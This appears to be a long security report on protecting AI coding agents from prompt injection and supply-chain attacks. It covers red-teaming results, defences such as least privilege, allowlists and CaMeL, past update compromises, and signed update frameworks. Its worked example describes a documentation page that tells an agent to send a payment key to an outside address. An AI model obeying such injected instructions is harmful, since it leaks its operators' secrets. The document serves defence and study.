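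Every model failed at least some of the time. The most and least robust were both hosted: attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate for Kimi K2, an open-weight model, was 4.8%. The researchers then collected 2,679 successful attacks and reran them on all the models, plus two new ones. (Models that can't process images faced a slightly smaller set.)

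| Model | Weights | Share of collected attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Open | 53% |
| Amazon Nova 1 Premier | Closed | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 45% |
| Kimi K2 without reasoning | Open | 35% |
| Kimi K2 with reasoning | Open | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 2.5% |

Open-weight models were generally among the more vulnerable, but so were Amazon's. Reasoning seems to have helped Kimi K2 a little here, but it made the Qwen3 models in *MCPTox* much more vulnerable. Switching reasoning on or off is therefore not a reliable defence.

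The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped to analyse the competition, stresses in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that more capable models were not uniformly more robust. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between capability and robustness, which was not statistically significant. They think a model's family and training matter more.

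They also found that attacks carry over from strong models to weak ones much better than the reverse. The 44 collected attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. People who run a local model therefore have reason to worry about attacks developed against a hosted one.

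CAISI's tests suggest that open-weight models are improving. In September 2025, NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, reported in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow malicious instructions. The evaluation compared Chinese and American models, and the American ones included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, so the result is weak evidence about open-weight models in general.

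CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) covered a model that was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released that June. CAISI ran it as an office agent with synthetic emails, calendar events and documents, and inserted attacks into that data. For each model and task, CAISI chose the most effective of 31 public attacks in a trial run and used it in the real test. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

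CAISI also used an automated system that repeatedly searches for attacks tailored to a particular model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds of attack than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed US models. The ranking is tentative because the test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it, with five runs per model. CAISI and its British counterpart later assessed the open-weight Kimi K3, but they focused on the model's hacking abilities rather than its resistance to hijacking.

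### Why the percentages are not comparable

Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro had success rates of 8.5% and 45% in the same study. The lower rate covers all attempts, including those of beginners trying things out, while the higher rate covers only attacks that had already worked on at least one model. Wang and colleagues calculated their 36.5% differently, using a fixed set of attacks and leaving out invalid responses.

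Where the hostile text appears also matters. Wang and colleagues took attacks from a benchmark that puts them in tool results and moved them into tool descriptions. Against Qwen3-8B with reasoning, the moved attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for attacks written for descriptions. An operator therefore can't assume that a model that scores well against attacks in retrieved web pages will also resist attacks in changed tool definitions.

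Then there is the attacker's effort. In an early experiment on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a hosted model from 2024, CAISI found that new attacks developed for the test succeeded 81% of the time, against 11% for the best existing attack. Allowing repeated attempts also raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, as Weights & Biases, which makes tools for AI developers, reported. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

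P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

At the competition's success rates, an attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success after about 20 attempts on Kimi K2 and about 200 on Claude Opus 4.5. Real attempts aren't independent, and the competitors could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew which action to aim for, information that real attackers often lack. Even so, whoever controls Heron's documentation service gets a new attempt with every query, so a more robust model gives the operator more time before an attack is likely to succeed.

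Comparing models within one test is much safer than comparing percentages across tests, though even then the ranking may change with the task.

### Are open-weight agents more exposed?

CBS News expressed the common view in its October 2026 headline, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The 2026 results mostly support it when open-weight models are compared with the best hosted models. They don't show that publishing a model's weights makes it more likely to follow strangers' instructions, and several different causes are easy to confuse.

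Training probably explains much of the gap. Gemini 3 Pro resisted injected instructions far better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and both are closed, while GLM-5.2 did better than earlier open-weight models even though people run it the same way. Developers can train open-weight models to resist injected instructions, as Meta did with SecAlign, although SecAlign was still among the generally less robust open-weight models in the competition.

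Hosting adds protections that are not in the weights. In its hijacking tests, CAISI left the providers' safeguards on for the hosted US models, including any classifiers that screen inputs or outputs. It downloaded the open-weight models and ran them on its own servers without adding safeguards. The comparison fairly reflects what a customer gets in each case, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from the models themselves. An operator could add a filter to a local model but would then have to maintain it. According to *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026), many organisations that adopt open-weight models for greater control are not addressing the risks.

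Hosted models also get fixes sooner. The competition's organisers gave developers the attacks that had worked on their models. Providers can use these in retraining, but a local copy doesn't change until its operator installs new weights. The organisers have also published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen and on none of the closed models, so anyone still running the tested version of Qwen is exposed to them.

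A provider that can improve a model overnight can also make it worse or break a customer's agent. This is another channel for remote control, and a large one, that locally run models don't have. A local operator can keep the weights fixed, record everything the model reads, replay an incident later on exactly the same model, and disconnect the agent. According to the research firm Forrester, Hugging Face responded to a break-in by using a self-hosted copy of GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 events in hours, which kept the stolen credentials inside its own systems.

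An open-weight agent with default settings and a live internet connection is therefore probably more exposed than the same agent on one of the best hosted models, but strict limits on its tools and network may well make it less exposed. Most of those limits would also work with a hosted model, though the agent would always need a connection to the provider.

### Limiting what the agent can do

*MCPSecBench* (2025), a security benchmark for MCP, divides protections into checks before a server runs and rules applied while it is in use. The rules matter most for a documentation service. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training models to resist attacks is not enough, and call for designs that restrict the agent and keep untrusted text from influencing its decisions.

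Suppose the firm asks Heron to update the code that issues refunds. Heron looks up the payments library, and the documentation service returns the right page with an added instruction, much as in the ContextCrush test. The instruction is to send the project's configuration file, which contains a payment key, to an outside address. If the model obeys and nothing limits it, Heron reads the file and sends the key.

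**Least privilege** means giving each tool only the access it needs for the task. The firm lists the tools that the refund job requires and sets the files and accounts that each may use. The operating system or a sandbox enforces these limits, because the model might ignore a rule in its instructions. Heron's file tool can now open the source code but not the configuration file, so the attempt to read the key fails. Heron could still send the source code elsewhere or damage it, because the job requires access to it.

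Restricting access creates extra work and causes some tasks to fail. Next week's job may need the configuration file, in which case Heron will stop until somebody grants access. If this happens often, people are tempted to grant broad access and leave it in place.

**A list of permitted network destinations** limits where an agent can send data. A firewall outside the agent checks every connection and refuses any address that the firm hasn't listed. Heron can contact only the documentation service, the tool server and a package registry. Even if Heron has read the key, it can't send the key to the address in the instruction.

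An agent restricted to a list of network destinations can still send data to those destinations. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an injected instruction that makes an agent with permission to send email put sensitive data in a plausible message. Heron's tool server accepts bug reports, so a key could be sent out in one. The documentation service receives every query Heron writes, so if the service itself changed the page, it could collect data sent in those queries. A network list interferes little with an agent that always uses the same few services, but it removes most of the usefulness of one that does open-ended research on the web.

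**Approval for irreversible actions** means that the host pauses and shows the user the complete call before Heron sends data outside, deletes something that has no backup or publishes a release. If Heron tries to attach the configuration file to a bug report, the user can see the attachment and refuse. Code edits don't need approval because the firm can undo them, so a harmful edit may remain until somebody reviews the code.

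Approval works only if the user reads the request. If Heron does 15 jobs a day and each needs four approvals, someone at the firm has to answer 60 prompts a day, nearly all for harmless actions. Approval also fits badly with how people now use agents. Egan and Withers note in *Agent Security RFI* that people used to stay meaningfully involved while agents completed short tasks, but that long autonomous runs are increasingly common. If an agent asks for permission overnight, it has to wait until someone arrives at work.

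### Fixing the plan before reading

All three limits accept that fetched text may take over the model, and try to contain the result. A plan-first design instead keeps that text away from the model that decides what to do. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It works roughly like this:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no fetched text, and writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language.
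2. An interpreter, ordinary software with fixed rules, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When a step requires understanding a fetched page, a separate model with no tools reads it and returns a value, such as a function name.
4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may receive it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with the operator's policies. It may then run the call, block it or ask the user.

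For the refund job, the plan might be to look up the library, extract the name of the refund function, edit one file and show the change to the user. The instruction on the page reaches only the model that extracts the name. That model has no tools, so even if it obeys completely, it can only return a bad value. The plan has no step that reads the configuration file or sends anything to an outside address, and the page can't add one.

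The policy has to let Heron use the documentation, so a wrong function name would still end up in the refund code, correctly labelled as coming from the documentation service. Running the new code is riskier, because text from the page has influenced a program that may do things outside the plan. A coding agent therefore needs the simpler limits as well. The firm could require approval before Heron runs such code, or run the code in a sandbox without network access.

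On the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. An earlier version of the paper reported 67% for CaMeL. A drop of seven percentage points seems modest for protection that doesn't depend on the model noticing an attack. But the guarantee depends on the quality of the policies, which somebody has to write. Policies that are too strict lead to more blocked tasks or more questions for the user.

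The loss would probably be larger for debugging. An ordinary agent can read an error message before it decides which file to open. A planner that can't read the message has to foresee the possible errors or hand the decision to a model that has read untrusted text.

*Operationalizing CaMeL*, a later paper, points out that CaMeL treats the model as a black box, so an operator can put it around an existing model without retraining. This suits a downloaded model well. The paper also criticises CaMeL's use of Python, whose flexible features make it hard to prove in advance where a program will send data, and proposes a stricter language.

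Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, applied the idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen, which is difficult because such agents normally look at the screen before every action. Their planner writes a complete plan, with alternative branches, before the agent sees anything. On a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. This was a much larger loss than on AgentDojo, though the design improved the results of some smaller open models by up to 19%. Foerster and colleagues also found that misleading screen elements could steer the agent into the wrong branch. Because the plan allowed every action on that branch, stopping this required additional measures.

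CaMeL protects the planner from documentation and other data that arrive during the task, but it does much less about the dependencies the planner has to read. To write a plan, the planner needs the tool definitions. Its input also passes through the chat template and may include skills and the project's instruction file. If Heron's tool server put hostile text in a definition, the planner would read it before writing any of the plan. An operator who adopts a plan-first design still has to decide who may change those files and require renewed approval when their hashes change.

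## What past software update compromises showed

If Heron asks for approval again whenever a file's hash changes, the firm learns that the file has changed, but not whether it is safe. Makers of ordinary software have faced this problem for decades. Developers usually write the code for an update, and a build server turns it into an installable file and signs it. An update server then offers the file, and a program on the user's computer fetches it. Attackers have compromised updates at each of these stages.

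### XZ Utils: a contributor with a good record

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found on almost every Linux system. For years a volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it largely alone. In October 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches. The following year several other accounts, possibly run by the same people, complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to share the work. By March 2023 Jia Tan was publishing official releases.

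Version 5.6.0 of the XZ compression library, released on 24 February 2024, contained a backdoor, as did version 5.6.1 two weeks later. On some Linux distributions, the program that lets administrators log in remotely also loads this library. On those machines, the backdoor would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands. Part of the backdoor was in the release archive but not in the public repository, so people who read only the repository could not see all of it.

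Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test machine had slowed by about half a second. He traced the delay to XZ and warned a public security mailing list on 29 March. The same day, the US cybersecurity agency CISA advised users to go back to an older version. The backdoor had reached mainly test versions and fast-moving editions of Linux, and there are no known victims. Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan.

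The people who accepted these releases assumed that someone who had done good work for years would keep doing it. The firm assumes the same of the volunteer who maintains Heron's database skill. But a skill is usually a few pages of plain text that someone at the firm can read in minutes, whereas the XZ backdoor was spread across build scripts and compressed test files that hardly anyone reads.

Heron is also worse off than most Linux users were, because it installs a new version of the skill the night it appears. Linux distributions test new versions before putting them in their stable editions, and this delay gave Freund five weeks to find the backdoor. An attacker may not need to wait years, since the developer of postmark-mcp released the harmful version after about two days.

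### SolarWinds: a valid signature on altered software

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. Attackers broke into the company and put malware on the server that built Orion. Whenever a build started, the malware replaced one source file with an altered copy. SolarWinds then signed the finished program as usual and released it in updates between March and June 2020. A customer who checked the signature would have correctly concluded that the file came from SolarWinds and that nobody had changed it since it was signed.

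The security company FireEye discovered the altered update while investigating the theft of its own hacking tools, which it used to test clients' defences. It published its findings on 13 December 2020, almost nine months after the first harmful release. CISA's alert *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* warned that removing the attackers from victims' networks would be highly complex. In April 2021, CISA updated the alert to record that the US government attributed the activity to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

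SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version of its Orion software. The attackers could have entered any of these organisations, but the White House later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that they had gone on to compromise, less than 1% of 18,000. They may have entered some of these another way, because the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* on the case, summarising CISA's findings, notes that Orion was not their only route.

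Customers had assumed that a valid signature meant the program was what SolarWinds' developers had written. Users may make the same assumption about a signed agent plugin, but its signature would still be valid if somebody had altered the code before the publisher signed it. Such tampering may be easier to catch in a plugin, though. Many plugins are open source, so users can build them independently and compare the results, which Orion's customers couldn't do because its source code was private. There is also no build step to check in a skill that contains only written instructions.

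But a plugin's signature covers less of what the agent does. AIR's landing-page skill could have had a valid signature even after the page it linked to changed.

### M.E.Doc and NotPetya: a small vendor with a large reach

M.E.Doc is an accounting program that Ukrainian companies use to file taxes. Its maker was a small family business, but Reuters reported in 2017 that about 80% of the country's companies used the program. ESET found a backdoor in at least three updates released between April and June that year. The backdoor collected each company's registration number, so the attackers could tell which organisations they had reached.

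On 27 June 2017 the attackers used this access to release NotPetya, which looked like ransomware but destroyed data permanently. It spread between computers inside company networks and reached offices far outside Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk estimated its losses at up to $300 million. When US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers in October 2020, they put the losses of just three victims at nearly $1 billion. The often-repeated worldwide total of more than $10 billion is a former White House adviser's rough estimate.

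Nobody noticed the backdoor until the damage began, more than ten weeks after the first altered update. Microsoft then quickly traced some of the first infections to M.E.Doc's updater. The software's maker at first denied involvement. Cisco investigators examined its servers and found that the attackers had used an administrator's stolen password.

Maersk was exposed because an office in Ukraine used M.E.Doc software to file taxes. A company that ranks its suppliers by how much it pays them would have put M.E.Doc near the bottom, although the software's updater could run any program on the computers where it was installed.

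Heron's settings file is the closest match, because an intruder on one company's server could change it for every customer. But a settings file is usually less powerful than a software update, because it chooses among options already in the program. It can't bring in new code as M.E.Doc's updater did, unless one of those options names a command or a server. The firm also has more choice than a Ukrainian taxpayer had in 2017, since it could block the settings server or switch to another agent.

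Much of the loss abroad depended on how victims had set up their networks. A company that had isolated the computer running M.E.Doc would still have lost that computer, but probably not the others. Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs, limits the damage from an agent in the same way.

### Notepad++: a different update for selected users

Notepad++ is a free text editor for Windows. Its updater gets the download address for each new version from the project's website. From June 2025, attackers who had broken into the website's hosting company answered some updaters' requests with the address of a harmful installer, while everyone else still received the real one.

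*Notepad++ Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (CERT-Renater, 2026) reproduces the developer's two public statements in full, including a letter from the hosting company. The company found that the attackers lost access to the server on 2 September, when routine maintenance replaced some of its software. But they still had passwords for the company's internal services, and could have gone on redirecting traffic until the company changed those passwords on 2 December. An outside expert concluded that the attack stopped on 10 November. The developer's estimate of six months for the whole period runs to 2 December, so it is closer to an upper limit than to a measurement.

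The Notepad++ attackers chose very few targets. Kaspersky found infection attempts on about a dozen machines between July and October 2025. The machines belonged to individuals in Vietnam, El Salvador and Australia, a government organisation in the Philippines, a financial organisation in El Salvador and an IT company in Vietnam. Kaspersky can see only computers that run its own products, so there were probably other victims. The security company Rapid7 attributed the campaign to Lotus Blossom, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group, according to Help Net Security's *Notepad++ supply chain attack*.

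Outside security researchers noticed the redirected traffic and reported it to the developer. On 9 December he released version 8.8.9, whose updater checks an installer's signature and certificate before running it. Installers had carried a commercial signature since version 8.8.7, but this gave no protection while the updater didn't check it properly. The website's reply telling the updater where to download the installer is now signed as well.

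Anyone who downloaded Notepad++ from the website and examined it would have found nothing wrong, because the official file was clean. Users had assumed that everyone who requested the update got the same file. An operator may likewise assume that a tool server sends everyone the same definitions.

Signature checks would protect tool definitions less well than software updates. The attackers didn't have the Notepad++ developer's signing key, so a proper check would have stopped their installer. Even if servers signed their tool definitions, the company that runs Heron's tool server would hold the key and could sign one list for Heron and another for everyone else. To detect this, the firm would have to compare its list with other customers' lists or look it up in a transparency log, a public record that lets anyone check that all users received the same files.

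### Polyfill.io: a web address with a new owner

Polyfill.io supplied code that helps old browsers display modern websites. Developers added one line to a page, and every visitor's browser then fetched the code directly from polyfill.io. In February 2024 a company called Funnull bought the web address and took over the project's GitHub account. Andrew Betts, who had created the service but never owned the address, told website owners to remove polyfill.io from their sites immediately. Cloudflare and Fastly, two large web infrastructure companies, set up safe copies of the code for them to use instead.

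Many owners did nothing. On 25 June the security company Sansec reported that polyfill.io was redirecting some mobile visitors to a betting site. The altered code ran only on certain devices and at certain hours, and it did not run for visitors who appeared to be the site's administrators, so a developer who checked the site would probably have seen nothing unusual. Two days later the domain's registrar took it offline. In May 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Funnull and said the company had altered the code to send visitors to scam and gambling sites.

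Sansec counted more than 100,000 websites that used the service, while Cloudflare estimated that about 4% of the web did, which would be millions of sites. Both figures count sites that loaded the code, so they don't measure how many visitors it redirected.

Website owners had approved an address and assumed that the same people would keep running it. Browsers can compare a script with a hash before running it, but this would not have worked here because polyfill.io deliberately sent different code to different browsers. The firm has the same problem with Heron's documentation service. If the service were sold, Heron would keep sending its requests for help to the same address.

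A browser runs whatever script it receives, though, while a model may ignore an instruction in a manual, so a hostile documentation service is less reliable for an attacker than polyfill.io was. A documentation service is also harder to give up, because a coding agent still needs current documentation. By 2024 most websites no longer needed polyfill.io, since modern browsers had the missing features built in.

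The sale was public four months before Sansec's report, and Betts's warning was blunt. An operator who kept a list of the services an agent used and occasionally checked who owned them could have acted in that time without examining any code.

### LiteLLM: two compromises in one year

Attackers published harmful versions of LiteLLM twice in 2026. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that passes an application's requests to AI models. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that many teams run it themselves to put OpenAI's, Anthropic's, Google's and local models behind one interface. It therefore stores the access keys for every provider a team uses. The case applies directly to agents, because many of them load LiteLLM, either directly or through another package.

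On 24 March the attackers uploaded two versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to an upload token stolen through a compromised version of Trivy, a security scanner that the project had been running on its own code.

Both versions collected passwords and access keys from the computer. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the company came to report one of them. An MCP plugin running in Cursor had installed LiteLLM as a dependency. A bug in the malware made it start copies of itself until the machine crashed, and an engineer investigated. Without the bug, the malware might have taken much longer to discover.

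LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, whereas PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure fits the download count better. Users downloaded the harmful versions more than 119,000 times, which over 40 minutes would be nearly 3,000 a minute, compared with a normal rate of about 1,700 for all versions together. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installations were unpinned and took the newest version. LiteLLM's ready-made server image pinned its dependencies, so people who used it were unaffected.

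The maintainers then built a new release process with stronger checks and began signing their server images. In October an attacker used that process to publish malware. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, gives the company's account:

1. On 27 May an employee accidentally published a configuration file that contained the master key to an internal tool for running agents. The company removed the file but forgot to cancel the key.
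2. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation. The tool needed a token so that agents could propose code changes, but nobody had restricted what this one could do.
3. With the owner's access, the attacker obtained the tokens of two engineers.
4. The attacker tried to redirect the release process to a different source of code. Nobody approved the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the approval rule.
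5. On 21 October the attacker started a release with one stolen identity and approved it with another.

Normally the last step also required a special account locked to a device in the company's office. The company had relaxed this rule the same week to release fixes faster, and any two engineers could approve a release. Wang concedes that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway with the owner's token.

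The harmful version was available on PyPI for about an hour and three quarters, and as a server image for almost an hour longer. Cornelißen reports that the official process had built and signed the image, and that several general labels, including "latest", pointed to it. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. That is about 40% fewer per minute than in March, perhaps because more users had pinned their version or because Wiz and PyPI count downloads differently. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen cloud accounts to see which AI models the accounts could use. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin wrote on 26 October.

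In March, a user could have noticed that the new versions had no matching release in LiteLLM's GitHub repository. In October, that check would have been much less useful because the project's own release process had produced the file. Users had assumed that only LiteLLM's staff could trigger this process. The attack began with an agent that had far more access than its job required, so least privilege would have protected LiteLLM's users as well as LiteLLM.

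A similar attack followed within a month. On 17 November, somebody published two versions of Microsoft's package for building agents that contained a credential-stealing program. Both versions were gone from PyPI within an hour. Read (2026) reported the attack for Wiz the same day in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, when the cause was still unconfirmed.

### How people noticed, and why text is harder to catch

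In both LiteLLM incidents, somebody raised the alarm about 80 minutes after the upload. PyPI recommends waiting before installing a new version, for example for three days, which would have protected users both times. The same wait would not have protected users from the altered versions of Orion or M.E.Doc, which went unnoticed for months. Attackers who pick a few targets can stay hidden far longer than those who steal from everyone at once, because fewer people have a chance to notice the malware. Waiting also delays security fixes, so PyPI advises users to exempt urgent ones.

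Most of these discoveries began with a computer behaving oddly, such as slower remote logins, a crash, or an updater connecting to the wrong server. Security software also looks for suspicious behavior, such as a program adding itself to the startup list, as well as code that resembles known malware.

Plain text can redirect an agent, and antivirus programs and firewalls do not look for it. Suppose somebody edits Heron's database skill to tell the agent to include customer records in its bug reports. The edit adds no program to the computer. Heron opens files it is allowed to open and sends them to a tool server it contacts every day, so neither kind of software would have anything to flag. Detecting the change requires examining the skill's text or the bug reports.

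Malicious changes to text are easier to spot because defenders can read it. Hardly anyone could have found the altered part of Orion by looking at the installed file, but a changed sentence in a skill is obvious to anyone who compares the old version with the new one. Checking every change is harder in practice because an agent may load dozens of such files, and they often change for good reasons.

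| Case | Assumption that failed | Control that would have helped | Control that would not have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils (2024) | A contributor with years of good work will make a safe release | Comparing the release archive with the public repository | Checking who signed the release, because the attacker was an official maintainer |
| SolarWinds (2020) | A valid signature means the program is what the developers wrote | Building the program again on a separate system and comparing the two before signing | Checking the signature, which was genuine |
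| M.E.Doc and NotPetya (2017) | A small supplier is a small risk | Separating the accounting computer from the rest of the network | Waiting a few days before each update, because the backdoor stayed hidden for ten weeks |
| Notepad++ (2025) | Everyone who asks for the update gets the same file | An updater that checks the installer's signature | Examining the official installer, which was clean |
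| Polyfill.io (2024) | The same people will stay behind a web address | Keeping a reviewed copy of the code on the website's own server | Comparing the code with one fixed hash, because the service sent different code to different browsers |
| LiteLLM (October 2026) | The official release process runs only when the project's staff want it to | Pinning an earlier version, or waiting three days | Requiring two people to approve a release, because the attacker had two stolen identities and could switch the rule off |

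## How signed update frameworks work

SolarWinds' customers received altered software with a valid signature. Unaltered software with a valid signature can also be unsafe. Suppose a publisher signs version 4 of a program, discovers a security hole and signs version 5 to fix it. The signature on version 4 stays valid, so anyone who can answer a user's download request can still send version 4, and an updater that checks only the signature will accept it.

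### What a single signature leaves out

In *A Look In the Mirror*, Cappos, Samuel and colleagues (2008) studied ten package managers, the programs that install and update software on Linux and similar systems. Three used no signatures. The other seven checked signatures on the packages, on their descriptions, or on a single top-level file containing the hashes of those descriptions. The researchers found that an attacker who could answer download requests but had no signing key could harm users of all ten.

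In a replay attack, the attacker offers an old, correctly signed package with a known security hole. Most package managers refused to replace an installed program with an older version, so replays against them worked only when the user was installing a program for the first time. A later paper, *Mercury* (2017), explains that this gap is large because a repository may hold tens of thousands of projects, and the user's computer has no earlier version to compare against for those the user has never installed.

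In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps showing the user the same list of packages, so the user never learns about a fix. All ten package managers allowed this. They also accepted endless streams of data, which could fill the disk.

An attacker could easily get into a position to answer requests, because most Linux distributions rely on mirrors, servers on which outside organisations keep copies of the packages. The researchers used false credentials to obtain an official mirror at all five distributions they tried. They estimated that an attacker with a mirror could compromise or crash hundreds to thousands of computers a week. Some fixes were simple. The three package managers with a signed top-level file already had a date available, and only needed to check that a new file was no older than the last one.

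*Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) lists three things an updater must verify: that the files come from the publisher, that the information about available updates is current, and that files offered together were on the server at the same time. The researchers surveyed updaters in use at the time, including those for Firefox, Google's programs and several Linux distributions. None used signed files to show that update information was current, and those that checked signed files required a signature from only one key.

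Relying on one key is risky because attackers steal keys. In August 2008 somebody broke into the server that the Linux distribution Fedora used to sign its software. Fedora then sent users a replacement key in a package signed with the old key, which the attacker might have had. Around the same time, an attacker got Red Hat's systems to sign malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for remote logins. Red Hat kept its key in special hardware and believes that the attacker never obtained it. But Samuel and colleagues argue that an attacker who can get any file signed is as dangerous as one who has the key. The attacker who used LiteLLM's official release process in October 2026 had the same ability.

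### Four roles with separate keys

Samuel and colleagues designed The Update Framework (TUF) to protect users even after an attacker has stolen some of the publisher's keys. TUF is a set of rules and file formats that an existing updater can use to decide whether to accept a download. It doesn't install anything itself. The publisher places small signed files, called metadata, next to the files that users want, which are called target files. TUF's specification divides the signing among four roles.

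Each metadata file has a version number and an expiry date. Publishers choose how long their metadata stays valid. The table gives the maximum lifetimes recommended in *Tool release metadata v1*, which describes how the open-source project Morphir uses TUF to distribute its tools.

| Role | What it signs | Where the key should be | Morphir's maximum lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that clients accept for every role, including root | Offline | 366 days |
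| Targets | The name, size and hash of each target file | Offline | 30 days |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets metadata file | Offline, though some publishers automate this role | 7 days |
| Timestamp | The version number and hash of the current snapshot | Online, so that a program can sign every day | 24 hours |

An offline key is stored on a device with no network connection, and somebody has to fetch it to sign anything. This is practical for a root file that changes once a year but not for a timestamp that expires within a day. The timestamp key is therefore kept online, where it is easier to steal, so the design gives it the least power.

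The targets role can delegate, meaning it can let another role with its own keys sign for some of the files. In an early trial with PyPI, Samuel and colleagues created a separate role for each of more than 8,000 libraries, so a developer could sign new versions of one library but nothing else. To withdraw that permission, the registry signs new metadata that leaves out the delegation. If two roles can sign for the same file, the client follows whichever is listed first.

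Replacing root keys takes more care, because a client that accepted any new root file would accept an attacker's. Enough of the old keys and enough of the new keys must sign the new file. Suppose root file 1 requires two signatures and root file 2 requires three. Root file 2 then needs two signatures from the keys in file 1 and three from its own. A computer that has been switched off for years can catch up by checking each intermediate root file in turn. If an attacker steals enough root keys to sign a valid root file, the publisher has to deliver a new one some other way, for example with a fresh copy of the program.

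### What the client checks, in order

A TUF client starts with a root file that came with the program. When it looks for updates, it works through these steps:

1. It records the time and uses that time for every expiry check, so that no file expires halfway through.
2. It asks for the next root file, one version at a time, until there are no more. It checks the signatures on each one, then checks that the last one hasn't expired.
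3. It downloads the timestamp file and checks its signature, version number and expiry date. If the version is the same as last time, there is nothing new to fetch.
4. It downloads the snapshot and compares it with the hash and version number in the timestamp file. It checks the signature and expiry date, and makes sure that no targets metadata file has disappeared or gone back to a lower version.
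5. It downloads the targets metadata, compares it with the snapshot, and checks its signature and expiry date. If another role signs for the file it wants, it follows the delegation.
6. It downloads the target file, stopping at the size given in the metadata, and compares the hash. Only then does the updater get the file.

If a check fails, the client discards the new file and can try again later. Checking the files in this order saves work because most update checks end after the client reads one small timestamp file. It also gives the client a trusted version number or hash for each file before it accepts that file.

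The specification lists ten attacks that TUF should defeat:

| Attack | What the attacker tries to do | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary installation | Supply any file they like | The signed hash of each target file |
| Wrong software | Supply a different file from the one requested | Signed metadata that links each name to a hash |
| Rollback | Supply something older than the client has already seen | Version numbers that can't go down |
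| Indefinite freeze | Keep repeating outdated metadata | Expiry dates |
| Mix-and-match | Combine metadata that was never current at the same time | The snapshot |
| Extraneous dependencies | Add unwanted packages to an installation | Signed information about what each package needs |
| Endless data | Send data until the computer fails | A size limit on every download |
| Malicious mirror | Prevent updates from honest mirrors | Trying another mirror and applying the same checks |
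| Fast-forward | Sign very high version numbers, so that honest updates look old | Clients delete the stored numbers when root replaces the timestamp or snapshot keys |
| Key compromise | Sign a harmful update with one stolen key | Separate roles and several required signatures |

### Three bad updates

Suppose the maker of Heron's program uses TUF to publish a plugin, a tool manifest (a file of tool definitions) and a prompt file. Each has its own delegated role, held by the team that releases it. TUF's version numbers belong to the metadata, so each team raises its metadata version whenever it releases a new file. The plugin's metadata is at version 5, the tool manifest's at 12 and the prompt file's at 8. Snapshot 40 lists these three numbers, and timestamp 300 points to snapshot 40. An attacker controls a mirror and has saved every file the maker ever published, but has no keys.

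The attacker first serves all the files from when the plugin was at version 4. The signatures are all genuine, but the timestamp is number 280. Heron's client has already accepted timestamp 300, so it rejects the old one in step 3. If the attacker had also stolen the timestamp and snapshot keys, they could sign a timestamp 301 and a snapshot 41 that lists plugin version 4. The client would still have a record that snapshot 40 listed version 5, so it would reject the new snapshot in step 4.

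Next, the maker releases plugin version 6 to fix a security hole, and the attacker hides it by continuing to serve timestamp 300. No version number has gone down and every signature is correct, so at first the client finds nothing wrong. Under Morphir's limits, though, timestamp 300 expires within 24 hours, and the client then reports a possible freeze attack. The client still doesn't have version 6, because TUF can't stop someone who controls the connection from blocking an update, but the operator now knows about the problem.

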